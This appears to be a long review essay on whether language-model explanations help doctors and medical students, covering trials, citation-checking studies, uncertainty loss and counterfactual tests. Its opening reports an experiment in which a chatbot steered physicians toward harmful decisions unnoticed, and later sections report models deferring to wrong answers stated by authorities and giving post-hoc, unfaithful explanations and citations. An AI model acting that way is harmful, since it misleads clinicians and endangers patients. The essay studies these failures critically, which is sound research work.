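A chatbot can keep arguing after a doctor responds, whereas an error that a researcher inserts into a vignette stays the same. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which most physicians whom the AI steered toward harmful decisions noticed nothing unusual about it.

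### Real patients and repeated use

All the experiments on written explanations used vignettes, old records, stored images or simulated patients. A radiologist who misses a tumor in an online study faces no consequences, and may read more or less carefully than she would at work. She also cannot ask a colleague or order another scan.

Other kinds of medical AI have been tested in large trials with real patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would include those the radiologists had missed, were no more common with AI support. These results are reassuring about software that helps radiologists find cancers on mammograms, but they are little evidence about a chatbot that suggests a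 diagnosis and gives arguments for it.

The experiments also used far more wrong advice than a doctor would get from a current model. The advice was wrong in 20% to 35% of the radiologists' cases, 30% of the X-rays and half of the vignettes in the flawed set. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, following its advice would usually be a good policy. But a doctor who goes weeks without seeing an error might become less alert, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

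*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that doctors automatically learn when to distrust a model by using it repeatedly. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to treat each one with a drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and for nobody in the second. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

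| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. Treated patients had a 70% chance of recovery and untreated patients a 20% chance. The physicians treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive to the drug, so about 48% of that group would have recovered, compared with about 65% of the others. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered in each group would have thought the AI was correct. The physicians' choices can't explain the result of the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug.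 Physicians still thought the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the labels were untested, so trusting them at first was reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The AI gave no reasons for its labels. An explanation could have helped by giving the physicians a claim to check against the recoveries, but it could also have made the labels harder to give up.

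Long-term use of AI could also affect how well doctors work without it. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists who began using software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. In procedures without the software, they found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, and the software gave alerts without explaining them. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of doctors who read a language model's explanations every day. Students are still acquiring the skills that experienced doctors might lose, so the effect on them needs separate evidence.

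Time matters more in a clinic than in a study. Participants in the X-ray experiment took 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation and 42.8 seconds with a text explanation, and the assistant in the Spanish study made consultations 10.7% longer. A doctor with a full waiting room may read only the diagnosis, in which case a chain of thought would not help her, even if it helped a radiologist with no time limit.

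Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Missing a clot in the lung of the woman who became breathless after her hip operation could kill her, while confusing two harmless liver cysts might not change a patient's care. An explanation that helped doctors catch one missed clot but led them to make ten harmless errors would lower their accuracy and still be well worth having. Spitzer and colleagues note that they didn't assess how much harm incorrect decisions could do, and no experiment on written explanations has yet followed patients to see whether they did better or worse.

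## What changes when the reader is a student?

A doctor may reject a bad explanation because she knows the medicine, but a student is reading it to learn the medicine and often has nothing to check it against. Less experienced readers were also easier to mislead in several of the experiments on diagnostic decisions. Training may not solve the problem. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after training. Random guessing would have scored 50% if they had to say whether each output contained an error.

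The outcome that matters is also different. An explanation is useful to a doctor if she makes a better decision while she has it. A student should be tested without it, because she will have to sit exams and later treat patients unaided. A model could raise her score on a quiz she takes with its help without teaching her anything.

Many students already learn from models. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* reports that 80% of 438 surveyed students in Austria had used AI for their studies or assignments, most commonly to explain concepts and answer questions about medical content.

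### Explaining an answer from the key

Typically, a student gets a practice question wrong, sees that the correct option is C, and asks a model why. *GPT-4 generated answer rationales to multiple choice assessment questions* (Ch'en, Day and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which students did better on a re-test if they had received explanations of the right and wrong options instead of only the correct answer. But teachers rarely have time to write these explanations. Ch'en and colleagues surveyed eight course directors at a New York medical school. Three had no explanations for any of their practice questions, and two estimated that writing them took at least half an hour per question. Most of the directors took four minutes or less to review a set that GPT-4 had written.

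An answer key helps a student filter out bad explanations. In a 2023 audit, *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*, ChatGPT answered 234 pharmacology questions and explained its answers. Its explanations were wrong for 52 questions, and for 46 of those its answer was wrong too. A student who ignored the explanation whenever ChatGPT's answer disagreed with the key would have avoided those 46.

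That check stops working if the student puts the correct answer in the prompt, because the model will then usually argue for it. In Ch'en and colleagues' study, GPT-4 got 5 of 80 questions wrong, so the researchers told it the correct answers and asked for new explanations. The course directors rated these lower than the rest. Five questions are too few to show much, and some may have had more than one defensible answer, as Ch'en and colleagues point out.

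Answer keys can also be wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of answers for Spain's residency exam, which disagreed on 43 of 773 questions. Thirty of those came from the 2017 exam, which suggests a copying error more than a medical dispute. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 questions that all twelve of the models it tested got wrong. One has a garbled option marked correct, and another depends on a missing figure. No clinician has reviewed the list, so some may simply be hard questions.

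Other answer keys go out of date. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, 2026) describes a Swiss question about which additional vaccine a four-year-old boy with eczema needs. The keyed answer is chickenpox, but that vaccine is now on the routine schedule, so none of the options is right any more. GPT-4o correctly stated that the boy should already have had the chickenpox vaccine, but then chose influenza and supported its choice with an unproven claim about preventing skin infections.

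No published study seems to have given a model a wrong answer key, asked it to explain the answer, and tested whether students believe the explanation. The closest studies measure whether models accept a wrong answer, not how convincingly they defend it. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 5.9% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a medical student and 16.7% when the prompt attributed it to a specialist. The newer models in Afolabi and colleagues' hint tests followed wrong answers far more often when the prompt stated them as correct. A student who pastes in an answer key is also presenting the answers as correct, so models would probably justify most wrong keys. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different models and questions.

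### How often are the explanations wrong?

Ch'en and colleagues asked course directors to rate GPT-4's explanations of questions the directors had written. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* compares explanations with answers in a field that has its own theory of disease. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used 108 Spanish questions for which a physician had published comments on at least two options. Four open models gave a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option, and an LLM judge compared these reasons with the physician's comments.

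| Study | Explanations | Rated by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool* | 178, for correct answers | The study's author | 3.4% wrong |
| Ch'en and colleagues | 80 sets, one per question | Eight course directors | 77.5% very accurate, 20% somewhat accurate, 2.5% somewhat inaccurate |
| *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations* | 209, for correct answers | One reviewer | 33% wrong |
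| Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues | 60 to 79 correct answers per model | Llama-3.3-70B | 13% to 38% rejected a wrong option for a bad reason |

These rates aren't comparable. The Spanish study counts an answer as faulty if even one wrong option was rejected for a bad reason. The judge marked 11% to 21% of the individual reasons for rejecting wrong options as wrong. The Taiwanese figure is weak evidence about ordinary medicine, because GPT-4 answered fewer than half of those questions correctly. The course directors' ratings are more relevant to a medical school, but only one director rated each set. The directors would have used 53 of the 80 sets without changes and rejected two outright.

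No physician has checked the judge's ratings in the Spanish study, and the judge made at least one clear mistake. Three models rejected the statement that a patient with diabetic kidney disease was unlikely to lose much protein in the urine. They correctly explained that heavy protein loss is likely, but the judge marked this explanation wrong each time. The true error rates may therefore be lower than reported.

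Other errors were real. One question describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become swollen and rounded, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis because that disease "is not usually associated with digital clubbing". Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The physician had ruled it out because the clubbing came on too suddenly. A student who believed MedGemma's explanation would still answer this question correctly, but might well miss a later question about fibrosis.

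The models were just as confident when their reasons were bad, so a reader couldn't use confidence to spot bad reasons. Asking for reasons also changed the answers, and Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the same questions fell from 77% to 62%. All four models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, and none used extended reasoning. The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes.

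The kind of error affects how easily a student can find it. In Strasser's study, two doctors and a final-year medical student classified the explanations that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave for wrong answers to Swiss exam questions. With English prompts, 9 of Claude's 13 explanations and 5 of GPT-4o's 12 had correct facts but a wrong conclusion.

In one of these cases, a boy had cut his index finger and could no longer bend the middle or end joint. Claude correctly explained that one tendon bends the middle joint and a deeper one bends the end joint, but then concluded that he had cut only the deeper one. A careful student could catch this error from the explanation alone, because a cut to only the deeper tendon wouldn't explain why he couldn't bend the middle joint. She'd have more trouble catching the false claim about pulmonary fibrosis unless she looked it up.

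*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* examines newer models on Spanish exams for several health professions. Claude Opus, acting as the judge, classified 253 wrong responses:

| Main fault | Share of wrong responses |
|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | 39.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 26.9% |
| Confusion between close options | 14.2% |
| Dependence on an image | 8.3% |
| Misreading of the case | 5.1% |
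| Flawed question or key | 4.7% |
| Invented fact | 1.6% |

Clinicians didn't check these labels, and a second judge agreed with them only moderately (kappa 0.43). Still, outright invention seems to be a small part of the problem, and omissions may be more serious for teaching. In a 2026 pilot, *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, teachers had to correct nearly half of a custom model's feedback on short written answers before students saw it, and the major errors were omissions of critical safety information.

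### What students can do a week or a month later

In *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025) measured what students learned separately from how well they performed with a model. They randomly assigned 33 first-year students to take a ten-question quiz with ChatGPT, with other online sources, or with lecture materials and electronic textbooks. A week later, all the students retook the quiz without help.

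| Resource | Score with the resource | Score a week later, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Other online sources | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Lecture materials and textbooks | 6.6 | 4.4 |

ChatGPT users' scores fell by more than a third when they lost access to it, but so did the scores of students who had used other websites, so the drop isn't specific to AI. The later differences between groups were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Kalam and colleagues estimate that it needed 72 students. The students also used ChatGPT during the quiz, when they had 15 minutes and a strong incentive to look for the answer instead of studying the explanation.

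Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, report a much larger benefit. Second-year students in India spent an hour studying one family of antibiotics, the aminoglycosides, from textbooks. At least a month later, they spent an hour studying another family, the quinolones, with ChatGPT, Gemini or NotebookLM. About 100 students took the later tests, all of which were supervised and scored out of 30:

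| Time of test | After textbooks | After AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before studying | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Immediately afterwards | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| One week later | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| One month later | 7.8 | 15.5 |

This is weak evidence that AI caused the difference. Every student studied one topic with textbooks first, then a different topic with AI. Quinolones may be easier to remember, and by the second round the students knew that more tests were coming. After a month, the textbook scores were hardly better than before the students had studied, so AI was compared with an unusually weak baseline. The one-month scores also varied about twice as much after AI study as after textbook study, so some students may have benefited far more than others. In focus groups, students described AI as a personal tutor, but some also described letting it do their thinking.

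Roark, Choi and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*. They built a version of ChatGPT that asked students to explain and defend their reasoning instead of giving them answers. Forty-four students prepared for class discussions of Cushing disease and prostate cancer, using this version of ChatGPT for one topic, chosen at random, and ordinary resources for the other. The teachers who scored the discussions didn't know how anyone had prepared.

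Students scored 14.9 out of 16 in the discussions after using the AI and 13.7 after using ordinary resources. A quiz two to four days later showed no benefit (1.8 and 1.9 out of 2). On the end-of-course exam, students averaged 1.7 with AI and 1.5 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = .052). Each exam score came from only two questions, and 26 of the 44 students scored the same on both topics. The study compared structured questioning by an AI with unguided preparation, so a printed list of good questions might have helped just as much.

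Other studies provide less evidence about retained learning. Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, randomly assigned teams of final-year students to work through simulated emergencies with or without ChatGPT. This design tests how students perform while they have the tool. In a Sri Lankan study, *Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, tutors guided one group's use of AI. Median scores rose from 4 to 7 in both groups, and the guided group did not improve significantly more than the other.

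Few controlled studies include a later, unaided test, and none of those that do followed residents. They also compare whole ways of studying, so they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. A study that could would give all the students the same questions and correct answers, give a random half of them a model's explanations as well, and test everyone on new cases some weeks later.

### Learning how much a finding should count

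A student also has to learn how much each new finding should change her mind. Multiple-choice exams rarely test this, because their questions usually have one correct answer and present all the information at once. Medical schools can use the Script Concordance Test instead. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then receives a new piece of information and judges how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. Her score reflects how closely her answers match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*).

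Suppose the case is the woman who became breathless ten days after her hip replacement, and the proposed diagnosis is a clot in the lung. The new information is that her chest X-ray is clear. Ten experts answer first, and in the usual scoring method, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. With invented votes, the credits would be:

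| Answer | The clot is now... | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | much less likely | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | less likely | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | no more or less likely | 3 | 0.50 |
| +1 | more likely | 6 | 1.00 |
| +2 | much more likely | 1 | 0.17 |

Partial credit allows for disagreement among good doctors. Scores tend to rise with experience. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists on a cancer radiotherapy version of the test.

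In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), McCoy and colleagues gave the test to ten language models, using 750 questions from ten international collections, and compared them with medical students, residents and senior physicians. Jiang and colleagues report that even models designed to reason at length scored much lower on it than on multiple-choice exams. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. According to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the models often scored below senior residents.

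The models may have lost some marks because of how they used the scale. In the invented example, an answer of +2 is in the right direction but earns only 0.17. The scores also measure agreement with the panel rather than whether an answer is true, and the models are now at least a year old. But the pattern fits the later finding by Rao and colleagues that models settled on one diagnosis too early.

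Answers to the Script Concordance Test are numbers, not explanations, so they can't directly show what a student would read. Strasser gives an example of such an explanation. A 20-year-old man develops a fever, swollen lymph nodes, an enlarged spleen and low blood counts a few weeks after a trip to the tropics. The correct answer in the key is acute HIV infection, but GPT-4o chose dengue fever and called the picture "typical" of it. The reviewers thought it had given the trip too much weight. A student who reads many explanations like this could come to believe that one striking clue settles a case, and she might stop asking what evidence would change her mind. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but researchers could give students the Script Concordance Test before and after a term of studying with a model.

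### Cheap tutoring and skills that never form

Educators who favor these tools point out that good teaching is scarce. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, hope that AI can provide something like one-to-one tutoring, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom found raised students' performance by about two standard deviations. They cite a 2025 randomized trial in which students using a personalized AI platform scored 84.5 on average, compared with 81.7 for the others. The gain is small and could be due to extra study, since daily study time also rose by 41.5%. If the platform made students study longer, the gain still counts in its favor.

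Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, give practical reasons for using these models in teaching. Teaching in an emergency department happens in short, interrupted conversations, and a trainee may go months without seeing a particular poisoning. A model can explain a protocol between shifts or let her practice treating a rare case. However, many of the 53 studies they reviewed were exploratory or descriptive, and the results were too varied to combine.

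The same two reviews also describe the main fear, that trainees will let a model do the reasoning they need to practice. Liu and colleagues call the result "never-skilling". For example, a student who always asks a model to list the causes of sudden breathlessness may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem herself. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which trainees who relied heavily on AI did worse on measures of critical thinking. But the correlation can't show whether the reliance on AI came first, and students who find reasoning difficult may turn to AI more often.

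The Polish study of experienced endoscopists doesn't settle the question either, and Sánchez considers its result only a signal that needs further testing. Researchers would have to follow students through years of training to observe never-skilling.

One possible safeguard is to make students reason first. Liu and colleagues describe a method of supervision called DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own diagnosis and reasons before they see the model's. This gives students practice in reasoning and something to compare with the model's explanation. When their reasoning and the explanation disagree, they may still need a teacher or a textbook to find out which is wrong.

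## Could we check something other than the explanation?

A reader who doubts a model's explanation can look up its claims, change a fact in the case and ask again, or find out how often the model has been right about similar patients. Researchers disagree about how far such checks could replace a faithful explanation.

### Is faithfulness necessary?

Afolabi and colleagues argue that people need to understand why a model succeeds or fails before they can expect its performance to hold up in new conditions. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, also put understanding how a medical model reasons ahead of measuring its accuracy.

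In an invented example, doctors at one hospital order a D-dimer, a blood test for clotting, only when they already suspect a clot. A model trained on their records learns that patients who had the test often have a clot, and it predicts well there. Another hospital gives the test to every breathless patient. When it adopts the model, the model starts diagnosing clots in people with asthma. The second hospital could have foreseen this from a faithful explanation ("someone ordered a D-dimer"), but not from a merely plausible one about the patient's pulse and oxygen level.

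Nobody can yet guarantee that a particular explanation is faithful. Hint tests and ablation tests estimate how often a model's explanations go wrong, but they can't establish whether the one a doctor is reading is faithful. The hospital could find the problem without any explanation, by deleting the test order from some records and checking whether the diagnoses change. But somebody would have to suspect the test order first, and faithful explanations would be most valuable for problems that nobody suspects.

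Others would settle for claims that a reader can verify against the patient's record and the medical literature. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, by researchers who built a citation checker, argues that much of the future of generative AI in medicine depends on whether models can substantiate what they write. Doctors' explanations are often reconstructions too. A dermatologist may recognize shingles at a glance and only afterwards mention the burning pain and the band of blisters on one side of the body. She may not have used those signs to recognize it, but a colleague can still check whether the patient has them.

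The comparison with doctors is only partly reassuring. The colleague can question the dermatologist further and knows from experience what kinds of mistakes dermatologists make. True claims can also support a wrong conclusion, as when someone wrongly concludes that the newborn has Ebstein's anomaly because the mother took lithium.

A more radical view is that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of single cases at all, and developers should validate systems by their results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, getting good results and confirming them can matter more than explaining them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood.

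Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors what they need for decisions about individual patients. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues object to requiring explanations of "black-box" systems, whose workings people can't follow, because developers would have to add the explanations after the fact. They call what readers get from such explanations "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. These critics were mostly discussing separate tools that explain an image classifier or a risk score. Their objection carries over most directly to a language model that writes its reasons after answering.

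One reply is that the results often don't exist. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, reviewed research on foundation models, the broad class of large, adaptable models that includes language models. Their search, which was not exhaustive, covered studies published up to December 2025 and found no randomized evaluation of such a model in diabetes care. By contrast, IDx-DR, a program that only detects diabetic eye disease, went through a prospective trial before the FDA authorized it in 2018. A chatbot is much harder to validate this way, because it answers any question and its developer can update it without telling anyone.

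Bjerring and Busch give another reply in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They argue that doctors may come to have an obligation to follow systems that outperform them, even though nobody can understand how those systems work, and that this conflicts with making decisions together with patients. A woman choosing between two cancer treatments may want to know whether the recommendation took account of her wish to have children, and she can't learn that from the system's success rate, however high it is.

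Much of this disagreement arises because people have different needs. Auditors need faithfulness, but a hospital choosing between two products should probably care most about results, and a doctor with one patient needs claims she can check.

### Checking each claim

Someone verifying an explanation, or a program doing it automatically, works in four steps:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims.
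2. Find the source for each claim, either in the patient's record or in the literature the model cites.
3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Decide whether its text supports the claim.

For the woman who became breathless after her hip replacement, the first doctor's explanation contains claims about her operation, calf and pulse, which we can confirm from her record, and a rule about the Wells score, which we can confirm from a guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for this user and this decision. A study of young athletes might support a sentence word for word and still be a poor guide to a 58-year-old after surgery.

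Several teams have measured how often medical citations pass such checks. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, the checker behind the Stanford article, and ran it on seven models' answers to 800 questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers citations in answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, for about 3,500 health questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models passages from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation.

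| Study | What was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whole responses | 50% to 90% not fully supported, depending on the model |
| *OpenBioRQ* | 4,649 citations of real papers | 37% supported the claim, 47% partly supported it, 16% pointed to the wrong paper |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 cited statements | About 57% supported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Every clinical claim in the answers | 13% to 78% fully supported by an exact quotation, depending on the model |

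The rates aren't comparable because their units differ. A single unsupported statement fails a whole response. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, but nearly half of the responses failed. The judges for *OpenBioRQ* read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may fully support some of the claims the judges marked as partly supported.

A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the claims are false. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, and the quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not the starting date. When another model searched the same guideline passages for the missing evidence, the supported share rose to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall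 came from quoting too little. A busy doctor who sees a quotation beside a sentence may still assume it supports the whole sentence.

The checkers make mistakes too. *Med-V1* (2026) reports that two small models built for this task judged citations correctly about 73% and 75% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5. Agnoli and colleagues found that their classifier was stricter than people, so they raised its estimate from 47% to 57%, with a confidence interval of 45% to 69%.

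Agnoli and colleagues' most surprising result is that support from sources had almost no relationship with medical accuracy. GPT-4.1 judged the overviews' accuracy using HealthBench, and the correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. Errors by the classifier and the judge would weaken any real correlation, but a strong one should still have been visible. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write an answer largely from memory and then look for pages that agree with it, though their study can't confirm this. If so, the citations, like an unfaithful explanation, would not show where the answer came from.

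We can therefore check a model's factual statements instead of trusting them, without assuming anything about how the model works. Checking can't show that the statements led to the model's answer. It also can't show that a supported claim is correct, since the guideline supporting it may be out of date.

### Missing facts and lost doubts

Checking also misses what the explanation leaves out, because it starts from what the explanation contains. Suppose the breathless woman's record mentions a severe reaction to the contrast dye used in CT scans. An explanation that recommends the scan without mentioning the reaction would pass every check. In the study of AI Overviews, 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content and 11% were for stated errors. A program could look for omissions by starting from the record instead, but it would need a rubric or a doctor to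 identify which of hundreds of facts matter.

Doubt is easy to lose in the same way. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" and the explanation says that the scan shows pneumonia, a checker that only looks for pneumonia in the record will accept the claim. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models make this kind of change. They collected 1,200 passages from hospital notes and pathology reports and used a program to label 9,184 findings with one of five levels:

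- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("cannot exclude")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- only mentioned as something to check ("rule out")

Three models then summarized each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. They dropped many findings altogether. The table shows how often they preserved the original level for the findings they kept:

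| Task | Ordinary instructions | Told to preserve uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 43% to 46% | 56% to 63% |
| Rewrite for the patient | 34% to 39% | 43% to 48% |

With ordinary instructions, the models turned 38% to 45% of the findings they kept into definite statements. Patients got the less accurate version, although they are the readers least able to notice the change.

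These percentages are rough. About a third of the labelled findings were definite absences, so the rates don't measure doubt alone. Reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample of the labels correct, and the published categories don't account for 7% to 16% of the retained findings. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, which are now less capable than the leading models. Du and colleagues tested rewriting rather than explanations of a model's own predictions. But an explanation has to restate findings from the record, so it could easily contain the same kinds of error.

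A better checker could catch some of these changes by comparing the strength of a claim with the strength of its source. Zhang and colleagues' judge did this and flagged 40 of Claude Opus 5's claims for overstating a recommendation. But judging strength is hard for models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled single findings correctly 78% of the time in Du and colleagues' test, and did worst on "possibly present".

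### Changing the decisive fact

Researchers can also change a fact that should matter and see whether the diagnosis changes. A clinician decides beforehand what the new answer should be, unlike in an ablation test.

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. Three medical specialists wrote each case in the patient's or parent's own words, then changed as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct. In an invented example, a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant has a headache, high blood pressure and protein in her urine, which suggest pre-eclampsia. In the altered case she has also had a seizure, which makes the diagnosis eclampsia, an emergency.

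The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate, the share of pairs in which the model gets the altered case wrong after getting the original right:

Bias Trap Rate = (original right, altered wrong) / (all pairs with the original right)

| Model | Original right | Both right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
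| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |

Adewuyi and colleagues also built a system that looks up reference material on individual details of the case. It lowered Claude's rate to 20.3%.

They describe the underlying fault as diagnostic fixation, which means keeping the original diagnosis after the facts have changed. But the Bias Trap Rate counts any wrong answer to the altered case, including a completely new one. GPT-4o with the lookup system got the altered case wrong in 60 of the 167 pairs where it had been right about the original (35.9%), and in 18 of the 50 where it had been wrong (36.0%). These rates are almost the same, so there is no sign of fixation here. The altered cases may simply have been harder. Counting how often a model repeated its original diagnosis would show whether it was fixating.

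Even so, getting both cases right is a stricter test than getting one right, and closer to what a doctor needs. A model that recognizes pre-eclampsia but misses eclampsia is dangerous, whatever the reason.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the answer options instead of the patient. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In the newborn's case, it would replace low parathyroid hormone. A model that had worked out DiGeorge syndrome should then reject the other options, while one that was matching words might pick the tricuspid valve because of the lithium.

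All six models did worse on the changed questions, despite being prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three each lost between 18 and 25. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models rely on familiar answer patterns more than their exam scores suggest.

That probably explains part of the drop, but the changed questions are also harder for anyone, because a candidate has to be confident that every listed option is wrong rather than just find the best one. In one of the study's questions, the original answer was "Reassurance", and a sensible candidate who no longer saw it might pick the mildest treatment left. No doctors took the changed questions, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the format. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length, had the smallest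 drops, and newer models may have even smaller ones.

Tests like these can replace an explanation as evidence that a model uses a particular fact. But they cover only the facts that somebody thought to change, and a doctor can't tell from a passed test whether the model's answer for the current patient is right.

### A track record on similar patients

To judge a single prediction, a doctor could look at how the system has done on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Showing participants how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, while stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants didn't report understanding the system any better, which suggests that people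 can learn when to rely on a system without being told how it works.

The article is about physicians, but its abstract describes the people in the study only as "participants". The result is a reason to try the idea with doctors, but it isn't evidence that the idea reduces their over-reliance.

For the breathless woman, such a display might read, "Right in 36 of 40 earlier patients with sudden breathlessness after surgery." That is more informative than an overall accuracy of 90%, though with 40 patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. The hospital also has to know what was wrong with those 40 people and decide which cases count as similar. For a newborn with a single great vessel, the hospital might have two earlier cases or none. An update to the model would make the old record less relevant.

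Where past cases are scarce, a second model could estimate how well a diagnosis fits the patient. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried this on 392 published cases. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read each case up to the diagnosis and then measured how predictable each suggested diagnosis was as the next piece of text. If the diagnosis has N tokens and the model gives each one a probability pᵢ, then:

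perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A lower perplexity means the diagnosis was more predictable. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2.

Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43, compared with 133 for incorrect ones, but the ranges overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The correct diagnosis usually scored better than the average wrong one on the same list, but not reliably better than the best-scoring wrong one, which is the one most likely to mislead a doctor. Perplexity also depends on how common the words are, so a rare disease could look like a bad fit just because its name is unusual.

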